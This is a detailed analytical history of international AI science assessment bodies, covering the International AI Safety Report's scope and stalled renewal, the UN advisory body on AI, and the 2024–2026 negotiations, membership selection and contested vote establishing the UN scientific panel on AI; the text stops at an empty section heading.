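Many researchers who study discrimination or surveillance think that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. The 2025 edition was a fair reply to them because it covered both, but the 2026 edition is a weaker one. It covers fraud, abusive images and jobs, and reports that some of the risks it describes have already caused documented harm. But it has nothing for a government whose main worry is a biased welfare algorithm.

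The politicians who introduced the report showed the same difference in priorities. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and the global South, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. The report is mostly about other subjects. India hosted the summit where Bengio presented it, so Vaishnaw put the point politely, but he was saying that its scope suited other countries better.

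Bengio's choice of a narrow scope was also reasonable. With 33 writers and less than a year, a report on everything would have been shallow, and governments had the fewest other sources on frontier AI. But the case for a narrow scope depends on somebody else covering the other subjects properly. In February 2026 the UN panel had only just gained its members, so leaving those subjects out was a bet on a body that had not yet written anything.

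One complaint is that scientists disagree too much about AI for any assessment to mean much. Climate scientists had decades of temperature records by the time they called warming "unequivocal". The Safety Report relies heavily on papers that no journal has reviewed. Its rules allow this because the field moves too fast for journal review, and require only that the sources be of high quality and that the writers admit their limits.

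However, the rules ask the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, rather than to reach consensus. A clear account of a disagreement can be more useful to a minister than a bland sentence that everyone could sign. But a list of views can make them look equally well supported when they are not, and the 2025 passage on losing control of AI gave little idea of how many experts held each view or what evidence would change their minds.

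The 2026 edition went further, drawing on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions. It also reported a "high degree of convergence" on the core findings. Bengio thinks the debate has matured since 2023, when it relied mostly on opinion and theory. He has a stake in saying so, but he has a point, since by 2026 the debate could draw on criminal cases and company test results. Scientists now agree more about what AI can do and how people are misusing it. They still disagree about the largest risks, for which the evidence is thinnest.

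### A third edition

Neither the British government nor Bengio appears to have announced a third edition since the second came out in February 2026. The contract with Mila ran out on 31 March, according to DSIT, and the department does not seem to have published a new one. Bengio's extension as chair covered only the second edition. The UK government has moved the reports to a separate website and promised that future ones will appear there, but has not committed to a date.

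Planning for the last edition began in February 2025, the contract started that June, and the report came out in February 2026. At the same pace, a contract signed in January 2027 would produce a report around September. Counting from the end of March, a decision to continue is now more than eight months late. That is long enough to call the Safety Report stalled, although nobody set a date for the next edition, and outsiders cannot tell whether a government is slow to renew the contract or is letting the project lapse.

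The participating countries have not yet chosen a long-term international host to take over the secretariat from Britain. The OECD is an obvious candidate because it has a seat on the advisory panel and supplied some of the 2026 scenarios. But if it treated the Safety Report like the Global Partnership's official papers, every member government would have to approve the text, and the United States could block a report it has already declined to support. The UN panel would leave the scientists in charge of the wording, but it already has its own annual report to write, on a much wider set of subjects. Keeping the secretariat in London would preserve the chair's final say and the focus on frontier AI, as long as a British minister continues to fund it.

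## 2023 to 2024: the UN advisory body on AI

A week before the Bletchley summit commissioned the Safety Report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He had first proposed the group in 2020, according to the UN's call for members, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. He gave the body one year, which he could extend, to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its first report was due by the end of 2023 and its second by 31 August 2024.

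### Members and money

The UN first planned for up to 32 experts, according to its *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Governments could nominate people, and anyone could apply. There were more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the advisory body's slides on its work. Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries, and they served in a personal capacity.

The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists six people from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from the United States and two from China. Eight members held government or parliamentary posts. They included Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, who co-chaired the body with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company. Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, each had an employee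 on the body.

The UN listed members by nationality, not by where their employers are based. Manyika therefore appears under Zimbabwe, OpenAI's Mira Murati under Albania and Microsoft's Natasha Crampton under New Zealand. The list is regionally balanced, but it includes a senior executive from each of three leading American AI companies without counting any of them as American.

Before any members were appointed, 28 civil society groups objected to the selection process in the Global Partners Digital letter *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They said that three weeks was too short to agree on joint nominees and that the UN had not published its selection criteria. They asked for six more weeks, and they wanted guaranteed seats because the call said only that members "may" come from civil society. Nominations closed on 31 August. Guterres did appoint campaigners,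 including Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, but he chose them himself.

The body's staff worked in the office of Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who was also a member. Donors funded the body. The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), lists eleven governments, the EU, the organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic fund. The list does not include any technology company, the United States, China or France. Four members held public posts in donor countries (the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Germany). The list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the body depended on any one donor.

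### How it worked

The members first met online the day after the launch, met for two days in New York in December and published an interim report on 21 December. The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) announced the report and asked for comments by the end of March. The report offered five broad principles, such as governing AI in the public interest, and seven functions that international institutions might perform. The functions ranged from the easiest, regular scientific assessment, to the hardest, binding rules with enforcement. The members did not say where governments should start.

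The members then spent about five months consulting. More than 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written submissions, and over 500 experts joined 18 "deep dives" on subjects such as farming, children and religion. The body also held more than 40 meetings with governments and other groups, in places including Davos, Moscow and Riyadh. The members met again in Geneva in March and Singapore in May. They wrote the final report in under three months, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and published it on 19 September 2024.

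### The seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report every year on AI's abilities, benefits and risks |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and discuss the panel's reports |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and look for gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data |
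| Global fund | Help countries that can't afford computing power, data or tools |
| Global data framework | Set common principles for the data used to train AI |
| AI office in the UN secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

The members estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated computing and training. The other proposals mostly needed staff and meetings.

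The panel would have 30 to 50 members from many disciplines, serving unpaid and in a personal capacity. As with the advisory body, governments could nominate candidates and experts could nominate themselves. The panel would last three to five years at first, after which the Secretary-General would review it. Members would meet mostly online, with perhaps two in-person meetings a year, and could add outside experts to working groups.

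The proposed panel would publish an annual report on AI's abilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agreed and where they needed more research. Every three months it would review an area in which AI could help with the UN's development goals, such as health or farming. It could publish a separate report whenever a new risk appeared. It would not normally do its own research, and would draw on the Safety Report and on work by the OECD and the Global Partnership.

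The members wrote that the panel should "operate independently, particularly in relation to its findings and conclusions". They did not propose a plenary of governments to approve the text, but they did propose a steering committee to set the research agenda, oversee resources and review the panel's work. They did not say who would sit on it. A committee of panel members would be harmless, but one made up of officials could keep an awkward subject off the agenda without changing the text of any report.

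The members also wanted the panel to go beyond assessment by reporting on gaps in governance, sending people to the standards exchange and coordinating work on what counts as an "open" AI model. Any definition of "open" would favour some companies over others, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models while OpenAI keeps its best ones closed. The Global Partnership had already shown that a body with several jobs can lose focus on its main one.

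### Why it was not an assessment

The terms of reference called for options for governing AI and, if the members wished, a plan for a new international agency, but not for a review of research. Much of the evidence the body gathered was therefore about institutions and opinions.

The advisory body's best-known figure comes from counting which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, chosen by its members and including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, including 48 of Africa's 54, had joined none. The sample leaves out the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021, so it overstates how far those countries had been excluded from AI governance in general. It still supports the narrower point that rich countries were settling many AI governance questions among themselves.

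To assess risks, the body surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries in May 2024. It found that 71% were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become much more serious or widespread within 18 months. They worried most about damage to the reliability of information and the use of AI in war. The UN invited respondents through its own networks and their contacts, so they were not a random sample. The survey also measured concern rather than actual harm. Finding out whether AI-generated disinformation had changed any votes, for example, would require studies of voters.

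A second survey, on opportunities, ran from 9 to 21 August. The UN invited more than 1,000 people and about 120 replied. The final report was due ten days after the survey closed, so the answers can hardly have shaped the recommendations.

The members described the text as a "majority consensus" that nobody had to endorse in full. That is normal for an advisory committee, but readers of an assessment would want to know which points the members disagreed about and why.

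### Why it ended after a year

The body was meant to be temporary. Its terms of reference called for two reports, and it delivered the second 19 days late, which is too short a delay to count as stalling. Guterres could have extended its mandate, but it had already recommended a standing panel to do the ongoing work.

The advisory body also succeeded by the other test, which is whether anyone used its work to make a decision. On 22 September, three days after its final report came out, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology that commits them to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces both to the advisory body.

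The final report can't have given governments the idea of a panel, because they had already written one into drafts of the compact by the summer. The interim report may have, since it put regular assessment first among the functions it proposed, and the members briefed governments on their work in January, March and April. The compact's passage on money is better evidence of influence, since governments rarely name an advisory group in a negotiated text unless some of them have read its work. In that passage, leaders asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI training and skills that "take into account" the body's proposed fund.

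The advisory body ended on schedule, so the people who had designed the panel no longer had a formal role when Costa Rica and Spain later led the talks about the panel's terms.

### What critics said was missing

In February 2024, David Kaye, a law professor and former UN human rights investigator, reviewed the interim report in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (Kaye, 2024). He praised its diagnosis that a few companies and countries hold most of the power over AI, but found that its remedies did not fit the problem. The advisory body's members wanted countries' rules to work together smoothly, which suits multinational companies, and never mentioned competition law, the usual tool against concentrated corporate power. Kaye was also surprised that they had left out the UN's own human rights office.

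The final report partly addresses his point by proposing to borrow staff from the human rights office and citing the UN's principles on business and human rights. Its proposals mention competition law once, as a possible subject for a workshop. The members may have thought that breaking up companies was a matter for national courts, but a Google executive was co-chair, and readers can't rule out that this influenced the proposals.

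Others objected to the absence of enforcement. The interim report's scale extended to binding rules, but the final report has no equivalent. Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members' work throughout, said in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the report felt like a "plug-in" rather than the ambitious intervention it had expected. It wanted the UN to monitor risks and bring countries' standards into line with human rights before working to spread access to AI.

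The body's terms of reference required it to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left little room to propose an inspectorate. The members also argued against creating an agency at that point. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear programmes because they need particular materials, most of which states control. AI is spread across companies and countries, and weapons that use it may be cheap to build and easy to hide.

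The advisory body's members listed developments that might change their minds, such as AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to an owner, or signs of "superintelligence". They admitted that waiting for such a threat to appear might leave too little time to respond, and they relied on the scientific panel and the dialogue to give warning. But governments would still have to negotiate after a warning. In the members' own example, chemical weapons, governments took 94 years to get from the first limits in 1899 to the 1993 convention.

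Still, a bolder report would probably have achieved less. Governments committed to the panel and the dialogue, which cost little and bind nobody, but only asked for further proposals on the fund and the office. They seem very unlikely to have accepted inspectors.

Global Partners Digital also worried that one office in New York would run most of the new bodies, leaving campaigners fewer ways to influence them than they had with the UN's scattered agencies. The advisory body's members thought the UN's efforts would stay uncoordinated without a central office. Governments later sided with the critics on one point, though perhaps for other reasons, when they declined to make the UN's digital office the panel's secretariat, as Oweke notes in his Council on Foreign Relations article.

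### One assessment or two

By mid-2024, two scientific reports on AI were on course to have the same readers. The Safety Report had a mandate of only one year, and the UN panel existed only in draft. In July, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how to handle the overlap. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), the paper that followed, argued for keeping two reports and making them very different.

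The case rests on conflicts that no single process can avoid. A government with no AI companies at home may care most about whether an app can diagnose crop disease, and will lose interest in a report about the most advanced models. But every added subject slows the work and gives governments something else to argue about. The paper also cites the familiar problems that relying on peer review shuts out the newest findings, and that involving governments wins their support but may soften the text.

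Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted the UN to copy the IPCC, with governments and scientists working together over several years on a broad report about AI's benefits as well as its risks. A separate annual report would cover only the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. This annual report would continue the Safety Report, but with a permanent home and long-term funding.

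None of the three possible hosts was ideal. The network of national AI safety institutes had the technical skill, but few countries belonged and China did not. The OECD was used to producing yearly reports but was unlikely to accept China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent, but it often raised money one project at a time. An article on the OECD's own AI website, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, welcomed the two-report idea as the beginnings of a solution.

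The advisory body argued for a single panel. Its members said that pooling knowledge globally was more efficient than "fragmented and duplicative efforts", and they thought one panel could be both broad and quick, with annual reports and special ones in between. Two reports would also compete for the same few experts. And if the independent report became the one everyone relied on, countries that had no part in writing it might reject the UN's conclusions as well. Pouget and colleagues acknowledged this last risk and conceded that if only one report were possible, it should probably be the UN's.

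Andrew Wyckoff argued in his Brookings article on the Global Partnership that the UN should bring together existing bodies rather than build new ones. He reasoned that small groups of similar countries move faster and others can join later, as the G20 did when it based its AI principles on the OECD's. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) had likewise urged policymakers to draw on the expertise at the OECD and the Global Partnership. That would have been cheaper, but the 118 countries outside all seven initiatives would have had to trust institutions they had no part in.

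The weakest part of the two-report plan was its reliance on the IPCC model. Pouget and colleagues warned that this model might be too ambitious, since later panels had struggled to match the IPCC's standing and the IPCC itself was becoming more political. The IPCC has since failed to agree on a timetable for its next reports, which suggests the problem is worse than they warned.

Governments ended up with two reports, but not the pair that the paper recommended, in which one would be fast and the other would bind governments to its conclusions. The UN panel and the Safety Report now differ mainly in the subjects they cover. The UN panel reports every year, and governments don't approve its findings. Its closest model is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which Pouget and colleagues thought would work less well for AI. That committee studies a fairly stable science, avoids the economics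 of nuclear power and has only 31 member countries.

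## 2024 to February 2026: how governments designed the UN scientific panel

World leaders decided to create a scientific panel on AI when they adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. They agreed that it would be independent, draw on many disciplines and assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, but left open how many experts would sit on it, who would choose them and what governments could ask of them. Costa Rica and Spain led eight months of talks on those questions, ending with General Assembly resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

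### What each side wanted

Costa Rica and Spain consulted governments in January and February 2025 and summarised the ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). In this early outline, the panel would report at least once a year, look ahead, issue early warnings and start its own research on gaps in countries' ability to use AI. A selection committee would oversee an open call for experts.

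The Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together with China, had asked in February for "a governance model akin to the IPCC". Governments would form a plenary and elect a bureau with seats shared among regions. The working groups would consist of independent scientists, nominated and reviewed much as IPCC authors are. The bloc also wanted the panel to commission studies where research on developing countries was missing. In a second statement on 14 March, the Group of 77 (2025) rejected the selection committee as unnecessary if states elected the bureau. It also asked for fellowships or training programmes like the IPCC's scholarships.

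The bloc argued that a panel needed "political legitimacy" as well as scientific credibility. Most of the leading AI companies and laboratories are in a few rich countries and China, so a panel chosen on scientific reputation alone would probably come mostly from those countries. Governments that had helped elect the panel's leaders would also find it harder to dismiss its findings. But governments can elect friendly leaders, and any one of them can hold up the work in a plenary, as has happened at the IPCC.

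Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, describes a more modest position in his Council on Foreign Relations article. He says the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, along with a greater part in nominating experts. He also says richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. A plenary and an elected bureau are much more than a tenuous link, so either the bloc reduced its demands during the talks or Oweke understates them.

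Governments found it easier to agree on limiting the influence of companies and UN agencies. They worried about companies because industry funds so much AI research, and about UN agencies because several have their own AI programmes and compete for shrinking donor funding. Oweke says these agencies fight over mandates, lobby governments to strengthen their own, and interpret the rules to suit themselves. Most governments therefore wanted the UN to handle the panel's administration and logistics but stay out of its reports and working methods.

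### The plenary comes and goes

Costa Rica and Spain published the first full text, called the zero draft, on 19 March 2025. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project that followed the talks, describes a panel in two parts. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to choose the subjects, name the heads of the working groups and oversee every report. The General Assembly would elect another 40 people to contribute, so governments would choose two-thirds of the members but none of the people in charge.

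The Group of 77 came closest to getting the plenary it wanted in the first revised draft, on 15 May. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss and give input on the panel's work. The plenary would also elect half of the 20-member committee that appointed the experts, and the Secretary-General would name the other half. CADE does not list approving reports among the plenary's powers, so even this version was much weaker than the IPCC's plenary.

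Governments discussed that text on 20 May. Costa Rica and Spain removed both the plenary and the committee from the second revision, which came out on 4 June. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted that the new text had fewer details about the panel than earlier versions. Oweke's account suggests that richer countries forced the change, but he doesn't name them. The campaign group Global Partners Digital published *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) on 17 June. It credited the first revision with important improvements but had "serious concerns" about where the talks were going.

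| Text | Who chooses the experts | How governments reach the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | Secretary-General appoints 20 leaders, Assembly elects 40 others | Through the members they elect |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee, half elected by governments and half named by the Secretary-General | A plenary gives input twice a year |
| Second revision, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40, Assembly appoints them | One discussion a year in the Assembly |
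| Third revision, June | The same, with at most two people per nationality | Up to two discussions a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with the limit on affiliation instead of nationality | Up to two discussions a year |
| Resolution, 26 August | The same, with both limits | Up to two discussions a year |

After negotiators dropped the plenary, the talks were mostly about the panel's 40 members. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The third revision required disclosure and barred UN employees from membership. It also limited each country to two members, which would have stopped the United States or China from filling a large part of the panel. But one company could still have had five employees of different nationalities on the panel. The fourth revision prevented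 this by limiting each affiliation to two members, but it dropped the nationality limit.

The fourth revision also dropped the promise, made in the two previous drafts, to give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments. The final text, five weeks later, restored both the promise and the nationality limit. The promise was probably a concession to the Group of 77. On the day of adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its core priorities, and said that nobody should mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on them.

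### What the panel may do

Under the final resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has 40 members, with "balanced geographic representation", who serve for three years. It produces "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, who must come from a developed and a developing country respectively. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

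The ban on prescribing policy is hard to apply. If the panel reviewed ways of labelling AI-generated pictures, it could report that most labels disappear when somebody crops the picture and that one method survives, but it couldn't tell governments to require that method. A minister who read that only one method works would hardly need the recommendation, though, and companies selling the other methods would complain that the panel had made one. The IPCC has worked under the same rule for decades, but its governments review the summary line by line and can remove a sentence that goes too far, whereas the UN panel has to enforce the rule itself.

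Governments also removed several tasks from the early drafts. The panel does not have to scan for future developments, start research or commission studies, though it could still discuss the future in its reports. The zero draft, as quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), asked the panel to assess AI's "capabilities" and to identify "model biases", but neither phrase is in the resolution. The panel could hardly assess AI's risks without assessing what AI can do, and the United Nations doesn't treat the omission of "capabilities" as a limit, since its website describes the panel's subject as "AI capabilities, risks and impacts".

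By contrast, the exclusion of military AI became stricter during the talks. The second revision mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the compact. The third stated that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, and the final text limits the panel's own activities to it. Military and non-military AI will be hard to separate, because armies and farmers can use the same image-recognition software. The panel can assess how often the software misidentifies objects in a field, but apparently not the consequences when an armed drone uses it and misidentifies a person.

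Apart from the Global Dialogue, the only formal contact between governments and the panel is a discussion in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The co-chairs report on the panel's work and "hear views", which they don't have to act on. These discussions are what remains of the proposed plenary, and they suit the countries that opposed it. But governments can also use them to complain publicly, and the co-chairs would be unwise to ignore a complaint shared by 134 countries.

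When the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, it may decide whether the panel and the Global Dialogue continue. By then, the experts will have presented only two annual reports and will have more than a year left in their terms. The Group of 77 had opposed any such review. Earlier drafts said a review would happen, but the resolution says only that the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue. It doesn't say what happens if the Assembly makes no decision, or how governments would choose the next 40 members.

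### The missing rules of procedure

The four-page resolution does not specify how the panel makes decisions. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments adopts the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and approval, and decision-making. The UN panel has no plenary, and governments did not name anyone else to write its rules.

Oweke says that governments couldn't agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted a vague resolution out of "political expediency". The earlier drafts help to explain why. Almost any rule of procedure would have reopened the argument about the plenary. Requiring outside review of the panel's drafts, for example, would have meant deciding whether governments could be reviewers and, if so, whether the authors had to answer their comments. Each side found it easier to leave the subject out than to accept the other's answer.

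The gap matters most for conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But governments did not say who reads the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or what should happen after a disclosure. For example, a member whose employer sells software that reads hospital scans could offer to write the section on AI in medicine. The member would comply with the resolution by disclosing the job, and the other 39 would have to decide whether this person should write the section, only comment on it or stay out of the discussion.

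Governments also set no minimum requirement for review. An IPCC draft goes through three rounds of comments before the plenary sees it, but the UN panel could publish a report that nobody outside the panel had read. They also did not say whether the 40 members must agree on every finding or can vote, or whether a member who disagrees can publish a dissent.

Letting the panel's members write their own rules has advantages. They know how quickly AI research moves, and they can change a rule that doesn't work without waiting for a yearly meeting of diplomats. No government can use the rules to delay a report. However, a government that dislikes a finding can complain that the panel made up its own procedure, and it will be partly right. Britain, which supported the panel, saw this problem. On the day the General Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on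 how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

### The Global Partnership's lessons

By September 2024, Andrew Wyckoff, the former OECD official who wrote the Brookings article on the Global Partnership, had drawn three main lessons from the partnership: governments should build on existing bodies, guarantee a budget for several years and decide what a body is for before it starts.

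Governments did not take the first piece of advice because the existing bodies on AI consisted mostly of rich countries. A panel at the OECD would have been quicker to set up, but the Group of 77 would have had even less say in it. Governments did avoid creating a new bureaucracy by having the panel borrow staff from existing UN offices.

Governments also did not follow the advice on funding. The panel has no guaranteed budget and depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. It could lose staff because of uncertain funding, as the Partnership's secretariat did.

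Voluntary funding is also hard to reconcile with the wish to keep companies at a distance, because the resolution encourages the private sector to contribute. An AI company could pay for the panel's meetings while the panel assessed its products. The main protection is that donors' contributions must be made public, a requirement added in the third revision after the Group of 77 asked for transparency about funding.

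Governments defined the UN panel's purpose much more clearly than the Global Partnership's, which experts and governments had disagreed about for years. Under the UN resolution, the panel reviews research and doesn't run projects, coordinate other organisations or recommend laws. The UN advisory body had also wanted it to take part in work on technical standards, but governments left that out.

The panel's job is narrow, but its subject is broad. The opportunities, risks and impacts of AI include cancer screening, job losses, electricity use, child abuse images and the possibility that people lose control of the technology. For the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio had 33 writers to cover a much smaller part of this list, and he still narrowed the scope. The UN panel has 40 members who also have other jobs, and every country can reasonably expect its own main concern to appear in the yearly report.

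### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* listed the criteria in the resolution: outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 got a place. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates.

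These agencies therefore had more influence over the panel's membership than one would expect, given that governments wanted to keep them at a distance. The three also supply the secretariat. The UN says Amandeep Gill coordinates the work, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO and help from other parts of the UN. Gill heads the UN's digital office, and his staff had also served the advisory body.

The zero draft had named exactly these three as the panel's secretariat. Governments removed the names, and Oweke says they were unwilling to give the job to the digital office. They asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including a working group of its agencies on AI. They ended up with roughly the arrangement they had deleted, though the secretariat's staff are not allowed to direct the scientific work or review the findings.

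The selection was also slow. Guterres sent his list to the General Assembly in early February 2026, three months after applications closed. In the resolution, governments had scheduled the first Global Dialogue for the summer of 2026, but they set no date for appointing the panel and asked only that the appointment be "time-bound". When the members took up their posts on 12 February, they had less than five months to elect leaders, agree on rules and write a first report.

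### The vote of 12 February 2026

Governments had adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

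The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she also said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

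The complaint about regulation applies poorly to the panel, since the resolution forbids it to prescribe anything. It applies slightly better to the Global Dialogue, because governments are supposed to use the second meeting, in 2027, to seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, though these would not be binding. The United States had also let the resolution pass without a vote less than six months earlier. Between then and the vote on the panel, Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international organisations, so the vote may reflect American policy towards such bodies in general more than its view of this one.

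The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its website doesn't explain how reviewers weighed scientific reputation against regional balance, or how they narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40. That is normal for an appointment but less satisfactory for a panel whose credibility depends on people trusting the selection. The agencies that reviewed the candidates were also about to work for the people they picked. The Group of 77 (2026), which had fought hardest over the selection process, accepted the result and praised the list's geographical spread.

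The UN's summary of the meeting records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Ukraine said it supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI ethics and regulation. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, and Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest. It couldn't vote against him alone because the Assembly was voting on all 40 candidates as a single list. In separate votes, governments might have struck out one another's candidates, but the single vote meant that the Assembly never decided on Ukraine's objection.

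Other governments used the meeting to suggest what the panel should work on. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice in it. Neither can enforce its request, because governments cannot direct the panel's choice of subjects or its findings.

### Who the members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

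| UN regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, UK, US (2) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, UAE |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
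| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The panel looks less balanced by workplace than by nationality. According to their official biographies, 11 of the 40 members have a post at an American university or company, but only two of the 11 count as American. Of the eight Africans, four are professors in Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Two work at African universities, in Pretoria and Kampala. Scientists who have moved abroad often know their home countries' problems well, and several of these members still work on projects there. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, teaches in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Still, an African government might reasonably ask how many members have recently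 done AI research on an African university's budget.

By a rough count, 28 members are mainly academics, three work at national laboratories or publicly backed programmes in Australia, China and Singapore, and seven have their main jobs in companies. The company members include Neznamov at Sberbank; the co-founder of Multiverse Computing, a quantum and AI firm; and Awa Bousso Dramé, the chief executive of CoastGIS, who advises governments and international organisations. The other two members are Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, and Bilal Mateen of PATH, a global health organisation.

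The remaining four work for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's laboratory in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral leads AI research and health work at Google DeepMind in Paris. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. The UN counts them as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. The two members it counts as American, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, come from universities in Minnesota and Colorado. Nobody on the panel lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

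Company employees hold only four of the panel's 40 seats, and the limit on affiliations worked as governments intended, since no company has more than one. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a dozen members could have come from six technology firms without breaking it. The four also have a stronger position than companies have in the Safety Report, because they help to decide the panel's text. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft can comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but their comments are not binding.

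There is a case for including company scientists on the UN panel, because people who build AI systems know things that professors don't, such as which tests engineers take seriously. The ozone panels relied on company engineers for the same reason, though on narrower questions. But a company's chief scientist on the UN panel may have to judge whether the products his company sells are putting people out of work. Even if he speaks for himself, he may find it hard to set aside his employer's interests.

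Some members have similar ties to governments. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Both serve in a personal capacity, as all members do. The resolution bars UN employees from membership but not government employees.

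## March to December 2026: the UN scientific panel's first year of work

The panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026, nineteen days after the General Assembly appointed them. Guterres opened the meeting, according to CADE's *UN launches first independent scientific panel on artificial intelligence*, and the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, co-founder of the Philippine news site Rappler. Governments had also allowed up to three vice-chairs, but the member list the panel published in July marks only the two co-chairs.

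The members had four months until the Global Dialogue, and most of them had never worked together.

### How 40 people organised themselves

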